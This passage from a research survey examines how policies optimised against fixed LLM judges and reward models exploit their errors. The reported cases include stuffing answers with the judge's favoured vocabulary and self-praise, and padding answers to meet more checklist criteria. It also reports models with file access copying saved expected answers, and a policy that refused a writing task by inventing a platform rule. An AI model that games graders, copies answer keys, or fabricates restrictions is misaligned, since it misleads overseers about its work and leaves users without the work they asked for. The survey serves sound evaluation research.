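Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, random errors mostly slow learning, and systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either reduce accuracy somewhat or have little effect. As an example of a moderate loss, they cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers from the model itself. A judge using these answers makes the same mistake on a given question every time, but the policy can't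 carry the mistake over to other questions. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The survey's evidence is narrow for the number of studies it covers. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so they apply that framework more than they test it independently.

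Ordinary software tests provide the clearest counter-case. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks from MBPP, a public benchmark. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. For comparison, Zhang trained the same model with about 105 tests per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

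The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow after the first training steps. The untrained model wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

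These mistakes were as repeatable as the "python" fault, but each was specific to one task. A faulty program that passes three tests for sorting a list doesn't help with a task about dates, so the policy had no single habit to learn. Some of the mistakes also weren't real. Zhang checked every program that the weak tests accepted and the stronger ones rejected, and just under half were definitely wrong. Two other small models gave similar results, though Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

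## How far can a fixed score be optimised before quality falls?

There is no general limit. Developers can optimise some scores very hard without lowering quality, while others are a poor guide to it from the first step. Between these extremes, quality often rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing. Most of the evidence comes from trained reward models, which give a text practically the same score on every run, so random scoring noise can't explain the fall.

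### A word-matching program as the reward

Researchers encountered this problem before LLM judges existed. ROUGE scores a summary by counting the words or word sequences it shares with a human-written one, and it always gives the same summary the same score. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to summarise news articles by imitating human-written summaries. They then continued training with one version of ROUGE as the reward, either alone or combined with further imitation. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

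| Training | ROUGE-1 score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| ROUGE reward and imitation | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Of the three models, the one trained on the ROUGE reward alone had the highest ROUGE score and wrote the worst summaries. Its summaries often ended in fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." The summary with that ending scored 50.0, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6, presumably because fragments add matching words without having to form a full sentence. A later paper, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), suggests that ROUGE's flaws grow when it is used as both the reward and the test.

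Readers liked the combined model best, so ROUGE was still useful as a reward when imitation kept the text fluent. But the experiment compares only finished models, so it can't show whether the ROUGE reward improved the summaries for a while before making them worse.

### The curve of rise and decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changed throughout optimisation. Human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and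 tracked the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The starting policy's gold score is set to 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. The coefficient *a* is the rate of improvement near the start in best-of-*n*, and *b* determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues calculated the divergence from the number of outputs:

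KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, the best-of-*n* curve runs as follows.

| Outputs (*n*) | KL | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, and the gain is gone at *d* = 5, which no best-of-*n* system will reach. Sixteen outputs capture almost 80% of the possible gain. With a worse proxy (*b* = 0.5), the gold score peaks at only 0.5 after about six outputs, and the gain is gone after about 150.

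The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak than the best-of-*n* curve does. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when *d* = 2.7 and returns to zero at *d* = 7.4. It can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-*n* curve has been tested more strictly. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

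Larger proxies had smaller values of *b*, so optimisation against them could go further and gain more. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

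The divergence formula is exact only if every output is rare and no two outputs tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*; Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*). The gap between this bound and the true divergence is large for coarse judges. If a pass/fail judge accepts half of a model's outputs, best-of-*n* can at most discard the other half, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at *n* = 1,000.

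### What later work has changed

Quality can also fall without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train summarisation models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Win rates again rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. When the KL constraint was loose, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse on the rest.

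The curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, but a simple parabola in *d* fitted about equally well. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. The smallest model deteriorated most easily, whereas policy size had only a weak effect in the earlier experiments. These findings are compatible because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is partly a better proxy.

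Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fill a gap that Gao and colleagues had left open, namely how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. They prove that no policy trained on *M* comparisons with a KL budget of *K* can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and *p* is the share of known responses that are relevant to a given question. The reasoning resembles the winner's curse calculation for prompt search. The best of *m* random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log *m*) standard deviations above the mean, and *M* comparisons can cover at most 2*M* responses. While *K* is the smaller term, the limit grows in proportion to *d*, like the first part of the earlier curves. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, because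 the data contain no more information about which responses are best.

Adding data therefore raises the limit slowly. If *p* is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-*n* with up to 8,192 outputs. A curve based on the square root of log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the highest gold score reached. For the smallest proxy, log *M* alone fit almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the square-root form is plausible but not certain.

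They also randomised the preference labels, which reversed about a third of them, and the same curve still explained around 95% of the variation. This label noise doesn't make the finished reward model's scores random, because the model learns from the wrong labels once, during training, and then repeats any resulting error on every run.

The claim that policy size hardly matters has held up less well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. LLM judges chose the better of two stories, and a separately trained 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. With judges that reasoned before each verdict, the largest policy peaked around step 130 and a medium-sized one around step 320, while the two smallest were still improving near the end, around step 460. With judges that answered immediately, larger policies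 did better. Larger policies may have peaked earlier with the reasoning judges because they found the judges' weaknesses sooner, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Goodhart's law without scoring noise

The rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure loses its value once people start to optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. All four can occur even when a judge always gives the same response the same score.

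This is least obvious for the regressional kind, which is usually explained by noise. It is the winner's curse again, and it affects repeatable judges too because the errors only have to differ between outputs. Suppose quality and a deterministic judge's fixed errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Best-of-16 then returns outputs that score 2.5 points above average but are only 1.25 points better, because quality accounts for half of the variance in the scores.

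Making a judge deterministic helps if part of its error was random. Suppose real quality has a variance of 1, and fixed errors and run-to-run noise each have a variance of 0.5. Removing the noise raises the share of a high score that reflects real quality from a half to two thirds.

Under these assumptions, however, quality keeps rising, only more slowly than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that something else must cause the decline in their experiments. One possible cause is unusually large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang study errors with heavier tails than quality itself, so extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. In that case, among the highest scores, quality falls as the score rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on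 quality.

Quality can fall under heavy optimisation even if the judge is wrong about only one output in 1,000 on average. Suppose the judge scores the other 999 perfectly, and their quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The output it gets wrong is gibberish with a quality of −3, which it always scores above everything else. The average quality of the selected output is 1.7 with best-of-16 and 2.0 with best-of-100. With best-of-1,000, it drops to −0.7, because there is a 63% chance that at least one of the outputs is gibberish.

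Extremal Goodhart occurs when a judge scores familiar outputs accurately but fails on unusual ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which longer ones were always better. The model learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, where extra length no longer helps. They attribute most of the decline in their experiments to this effect, and so interpret *b* as a measure of how poorly the proxy scores unfamiliar outputs.

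Even among familiar outputs, a score can rise without quality improving if the feature it rewards doesn't cause quality. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length may predict quality well, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any measurement uncertainty, so a judge that counts every word correctly could still reward padding.

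In the adversarial case, someone with other aims manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger models. A repeatable judge is, if anything, easier to manipulate, because a trick that works once on an input will always work on it.

### When more optimisation does no harm

Optimising against an imperfect judge doesn't always lower quality. If the judge ranks all outputs to a question correctly, best-of-*n* picks the best one, however wrong the scores are. The simplest case is a judge whose scores are all off by the same amount.

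Correct ordering is less of a safeguard in training, because the same weights produce the answers to every question and an update that improves one answer can worsen another. Suppose a judge exaggerates differences among excellent answers. One update improves an answer's quality from 9 to 10, which raises its score by five points, and lowers another's from 6 to 4, which reduces its score by one. The average score rises while average quality falls, even though the judge ranks the old and new answers to each question correctly.

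Optimisation can also be harmless when the judge is based on very little information. In the proofs by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy gives each response the average quality that the available comparisons imply, so a response that appears in no comparison gets an average score. The responses the policy chooses are then, on average, as good as their scores, and more optimisation eventually stops helping but doesn't reduce quality. Real reward models can break this condition by giving extreme scores to outputs unlike anything in their training data.

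Errors that the optimiser can't reach are harmless too. As the planted faults showed, a policy can't learn a trigger it never produces. Best-of-*n* is even more limited, since it only selects from the unchanged model's outputs. If the gibberish in the example appeared once in a billion outputs, best-of-1,000 would almost never find it.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways in which true quality can change as *n* grows. It can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The paper's theorem states that quality never changes direction more than once, but this requires that average quality itself change direction at most once as the score rises. Suppose outputs in the top half of scores are good, except that the top 1% are bad and the top 0.001% are excellent.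 Quality then rises, falls and rises again as *n* grows, because best-of-*n* first picks mostly good outputs, then bad ones, and finally excellent ones.

Khalaf and colleagues also deliberately produced a decline, using 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except among the highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. As *n* increased, quality rose and then fell. Even when only the top 5% of scores were reversed, a gentler selection rule beat ordinary best-of-*n* by about 10% from around *n* = 50.

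Recent work shows the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell as best-of-*n* chose from more outputs. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-*n* is optimal when measured by how often its outputs beat others, if *n* is well tuned. When *n* is too large, the method still exploits the judge's errors.

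### Why distance doesn't determine the harm

Quality often peaks at a certain KL divergence, so with a single method and judge, divergence is a reasonably good guide to the risk that quality will fall. It is less reliable for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then declined over a much larger range of divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-*n*. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

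Comparisons between judges can be worse still. Wahi constructs a model with only five possible outputs and two deterministic judges.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

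Without selection, average quality is 0.31. Best-of-4 selection with judge A doubles it to 0.62, at a KL divergence of 0.56. With judge B, best-of-4 lowers quality to 0.05, even though the KL divergence is slightly smaller, at 0.49. Judge B overrates the most common output, so its error affects selection even with few samples. Judge A's worst errors are on rare outputs and matter only with more samples. Wahi calculates that as the number of samples grows, quality under judge A peaks at about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

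A larger shift in the model's output probabilities can even reduce exploitation. In a second example, a model produces three worthless outputs with equal probability, and the judge gives one of them a point. Shifting probability from that output to another worthless one can take the divergence to 0.280 while the average score, all of it undeserved, falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller shift towards the rewarded output, with a divergence of 0.013, raises the average score to 0.40.

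Divergence does limit how much worse a judge's overrating can become. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width *W*, then

change in average error ≤ *W* × √(KL ÷ 2)

In the last example, *W* is 1 and the limit is 0.08, compared with an actual change of 0.07. But the limit grows to equal *W* at a KL divergence of 2. Since no change can be larger than *W*, the limit guarantees nothing beyond that point. On the illustrative best-of-*n* curve above, quality is still rising at a KL divergence of 2.

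### The same rule, a different accuracy

All these calculations treat a judge's error on a given output as fixed. But its overall error rate depends on which outputs it scores, and optimisation changes those outputs.

In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models solved problems and judged one another's solutions. The judges used greedy decoding, so their verdicts should have been almost repeatable. On maths problems that every model got wrong at least once, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the model that wrote them was stronger, in other subjects as well as in maths.

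Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. Stronger models are more likely to make one mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from there, which makes their errors harder for the judge to detect. Zhou and colleagues used a separate model to check for surface errors and found fewer in the work of stronger models.

The judge accepted correct solutions at high rates throughout, as did most other judges. If it accepts 95% of them from both models, its *J*, the factor by which a judge's random errors weaken the training signal, still falls from 0.63 for the weaker model to 0.12 for the stronger one. If 40% of the weaker model's solutions and 90% of the stronger model's are correct, discarding those that the judge rejects raises accuracy to 66% and 91% respectively. A better judge may not help much, since filtering with either GPT-4o or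 a small 7-billion-parameter judge added at most about 10 points for the strongest models.

These results come from comparing different models, and a single policy might not show the same pattern as it improves. Gupta and Joshi expect checks on a fixed set of outputs to understate how often a policy will produce errors it can exploit, but they note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning. They also point to the effect of problem difficulty. In data from Zhou and colleagues, judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, so moving a policy to harder problems would also change the judge's errors.

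The story-writing experiments come closer to a direct test. On pairs of human-written stories, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold standard more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold standard. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy on the human-written pairs, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

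The gold standard in those experiments was also a model that answered immediately, so it may have shared some preferences with the immediate judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the stories from policies trained with immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show a real difference.

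## How have prompts and policies exploited LLM judges?

Optimisers have raised LLM judges' scores by copying vocabulary the judges reward, adding praise for their own work, padding answers to cover more of a checklist, and inventing rules that excuse them from the task. In the one case where the researcher reran the tests, results barely changed between runs, so repeatability did not prevent exploitation there. But none of these studies varied repeatability alone, so they can't show whether a noisier judge would have been easier or harder to exploit.

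### A prompt that borrowed the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimisation in working systems. In most of these systems, a language model reviewed contracts or compliance documents, a judge scored its findings, and another model rewrote its prompt to raise the score. Nine of the ten test suites covered legal and commercial documents, and one covered code. Each suite had between 9 and 100 cases.

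Rerunning an unchanged suite usually moved the result by at most one case, or about 6 percentage points on a suite of 17. This is only a rough check, because it measures the reviewing model and the judge together, and changes in individual verdicts could cancel out. Still, the variation is far too small to explain the largest gains.

Each case in the compliance suites had three scores: whether the model classified a clause correctly, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its explanation agreed with a human reviewer's. An LLM judge gave the third score and relied heavily on certain standard terms. The optimiser found a prompt that made the model wrap every explanation in stock text full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model became no more precise at identifying faulty clauses.

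Some of the rise may have been deserved. The judge had earlier failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase, so the stock text may have helped other good explanations pass. The size of the rise is also uncertain. Three out of 13 gives 23.1%, but no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases.

### Errors in the code and labels around the judge

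A second kind of loop optimised the judge itself. The judge rated code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the program that read its output silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because the original judge gave many 4s and 5s while the reference scores were closer to 3. The loop therefore adopted the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

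The winner was in effect the constant judge described earlier, which is perfectly repeatable but useless. It won because the loop measured average error and not whether the judge scored good code higher than bad code.

Another version of the judge matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. This looks like the winner's curse. The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so if the judge still matched the same 12, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the gap may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Wahi also gives the tuning set's size as ten in one place.

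After each of four rewrites of the judge's rubric, the number of exact matches stayed between 23 and 25 out of 54, a range little wider than the variation between reruns. The only change that helped was telling the judge to give its explanation before its score, which raised the number from 23 to 28.

Other failures had little to do with the judge. In one suite, a software bug had labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one that lacked required tax clauses. When the model correctly pointed out the omission, the judge followed the label and marked the answer wrong. As a result, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the model's prompt. A more repeatable judge would not have helped, because this one was already applying the label as instructed.

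In another suite, models with file access found saved results that contained the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without file access. One badly written case revealed the copying, because passing it required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest analysis would do.

The report has one author, and its evidence comes from single runs on small suites with one family of models. Outsiders can't inspect the systems. Wahi recorded these failures while doing other work, so they don't show how common each kind is. They do show that an optimiser can exploit any part of the scoring process, including the deterministic parts.

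### A known bias in an LLM judge

In most real systems, several biases act at once and nobody knows the outputs' true quality, so it is hard to tell when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues addressed both problems in the experiments mentioned earlier, using a test environment called CHERRL. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each output against a rubric. A second copy checks only for the favoured feature and adds the half-point bonus if the feature is present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum, while the researchers track the rubric score separately to measure quality without the bonus.

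The policy trained either on instruction-following tasks or on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. For each task, the researchers tested four features separately: certain words, a fixed format, a friendly tone and self-praise. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring outputs. Both conditions required thresholds, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result. The choice of thresholds mattered most for the format bias, where the estimates ranged from step 301 to step 443.

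| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Friendly tone | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
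| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor outputs during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it was more common in poor ones. The test scores come from separate benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health.

Wang and colleagues define a bias's discoverability as how easily a policy finds it. Discoverability was greater for features more closely associated with good outputs. But self-praise, which policies took longest to discover in both tasks, led to the lowest test scores, well below those of the untrained model. This may be because self-praise tended to accompany poor outputs, so rewarding it pushed the policy towards worse ones. The words and tone biases did less harm on the health questions, where the policies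 still finished slightly above the untrained model.

The policy never exploited two of the biases, a friendly tone in instruction following and a fixed format in health answers. Both are rare in those settings, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy would have found them with much longer training. A run without exploitation therefore doesn't prove that the judge has no exploitable errors.

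The researchers define exploitability as how quickly a feature spreads once the policy has discovered it. In the health runs, the favoured words went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring outputs in 18 steps, while the format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. To find out why, they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature. It produced the required format in only 66% of 300 attempts, but managed each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The policy was slow to exploit the format because it often failed to write it correctly.

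The researchers also varied the size of the bonus. With the favoured words in health answers, exploitation began at step 133 for a bonus of 0.3, step 91 for 0.5 and step 70 for 1.0. They did not vary the judge's repeatability, but these results are indirect evidence of its effect. A judge that added 0.5 on a random 60% of runs would add 0.3 on average. Since a policy's expected update depends mainly on average scores, such a judge should behave much like one with a constant bonus of 0.3. The policy would then still exploit the bias, but would start later than with a constant bonus of 0.5.

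The planted "python" fault became harmless when it occurred only half the time, because correct answers could then outscore wrong ones. In CHERRL, by contrast, the bonus is added to the output's quality score, so including the feature always raises the expected score.

The clean score also comes from an LLM judge. Two of the researchers rated outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their ratings were reasonably close to the judge's, differing by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the clean judge may still have biases of its own. Other LLM evaluators may share the planted biases. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the instruction-following policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias.

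### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separately measures two ways a judge can fail when nobody has tampered with it. In a verdict error, the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. In a rubric omission, the verdicts may all be right, but the rubric leaves out something important, such as whether the answer's claims are true.

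One study trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, with criteria such as listing at least three symptoms, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the judge marked as met. Some runs used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training.

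Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They then calculated the share of these credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

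With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the proxy score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrongly awarded credit. The loss of quality also appeared on HealthBench, which used another model as the grader. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level.

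The policy didn't need an exotic trick. The researchers had a language model classify all 53,447 wrong credits, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.
- It treated something the answer merely implied as if the answer had stated it.
- It accepted content on the right topic that did not make the required point.

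GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but both models' errors occurred in almost the same proportions, which changed little during training. The policy apparently learned to write more of the kinds of answer that its judge already overrated.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not rerun the judges on identical answers, which makes the share of wrong credits harder to interpret. If a judge sometimes changes its verdict at random, some criteria will look newly credited even though the answer is no better. As real progress slows, these cases make up more of the new credits, so the share of wrong credits can rise without any exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this problem by counting all the criteria that the training judge marks as met and a stronger judge rejects, whether the credit is new or old.

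However, random errors can't explain the growing gap between the two scores. If a judge wrongly credits a fixed share of unmet criteria, it overrates the policy less as the policy improves, because fewer unmet criteria remain. GPT-4o-mini's overrating grew, so its errors must have depended on what the policy wrote, and a version that gave the same score every time would have kept them.

A stronger judge reduced verdict errors but did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. The panel of three models compared answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

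| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on content an answer should include and only 8.6% on errors or content it should avoid. Listing useful facts is easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They met more of the inclusion criteria and slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria, and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would have prevented the decline.

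The comparison without rubrics was not neutral either, because the judges were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, which disadvantaged the trained policy's style. The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The doctors' rubrics for those questions give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid.

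Neither more repeatable nor more accurate verdicts would fix an omission in the rubric. If a rubric awards points for ten facts and deducts none for falsehoods, even a perfect judge scores a long answer with ten facts and five errors above a short one with eight facts and no errors. It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Gupta and Joshi count this study and CHERRL among several whose central results rest on a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge.

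### When the policy also fools the final evaluator

All these findings depend on an evaluator that the policy has not learned to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that exploited both the training judge and the evaluator. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, one large model served as the gold standard. This model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges.

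When the judges answered immediately, most policies eventually got the top score from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With larger judges, the peak was higher and the fall came later, but the scores still fell even with the largest judge, which had 14 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty when training policies against that judge made no difference at any of the four strengths tested.

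Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, in step with the training judge's. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies were deceiving the gold judge. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits for success, one policy refused, claiming that the platform did not allow it to write text. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned this exact request. The gold judge believed the rule was real and gave the response a 9.

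The policy used this strategy consistently in the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The judge's prompt already marked where each answer began and ended and warned against answers written to win a high score. The researchers strengthened the warnings several times, but the gold judge still did not detect the strategy.

Imitating the gold judge's reasoning seems to have played a part. When reasoning judges were trained without this imitation, the policies fooled only the training judge, and their gold scores suffered as they had with the judges that answered immediately. The small judges may have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to fool one could fool the other. Measuring agreement with the gold judge before training would not have revealed this. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter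 judge without reasoning did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 compared with 0.88).

Liu and colleagues used judges that differed in repeatability by design, though they did not measure it. The reward was the judge's mean score. If the judge answers immediately, that score is repeatable apart from small numerical effects. The reasoning judges sampled their reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, so their rewards could vary from run to run. Policies exploited both kinds of judge, so using the mean score was not enough to prevent exploitation. The comparison can't isolate the effect of randomness, because the two kinds also differed in reasoning and training.

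The invented rules also worked on an evaluator that had no part in the training. On the creative writing tasks of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's difficult technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 90.8% on the creative tasks and 86.2% on the technical ones. Its answers added requirements that the user had not made and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the trick may not work as well on newer evaluators.

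## Which safeguards make a repeatable judge a safer target?

The most useful safeguards add evidence that the judge's scores don't contain, such as human ratings or results from a trusted checker. Rerunning the same judge removes only noise. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors alike. Only seven studies in their survey tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, and each covered only one task or a few models.

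### Averaging repeated scores

If a judge scores the same output *m* times and the developer averages the results, then

expected squared error = bias² + σ² ÷ *m*

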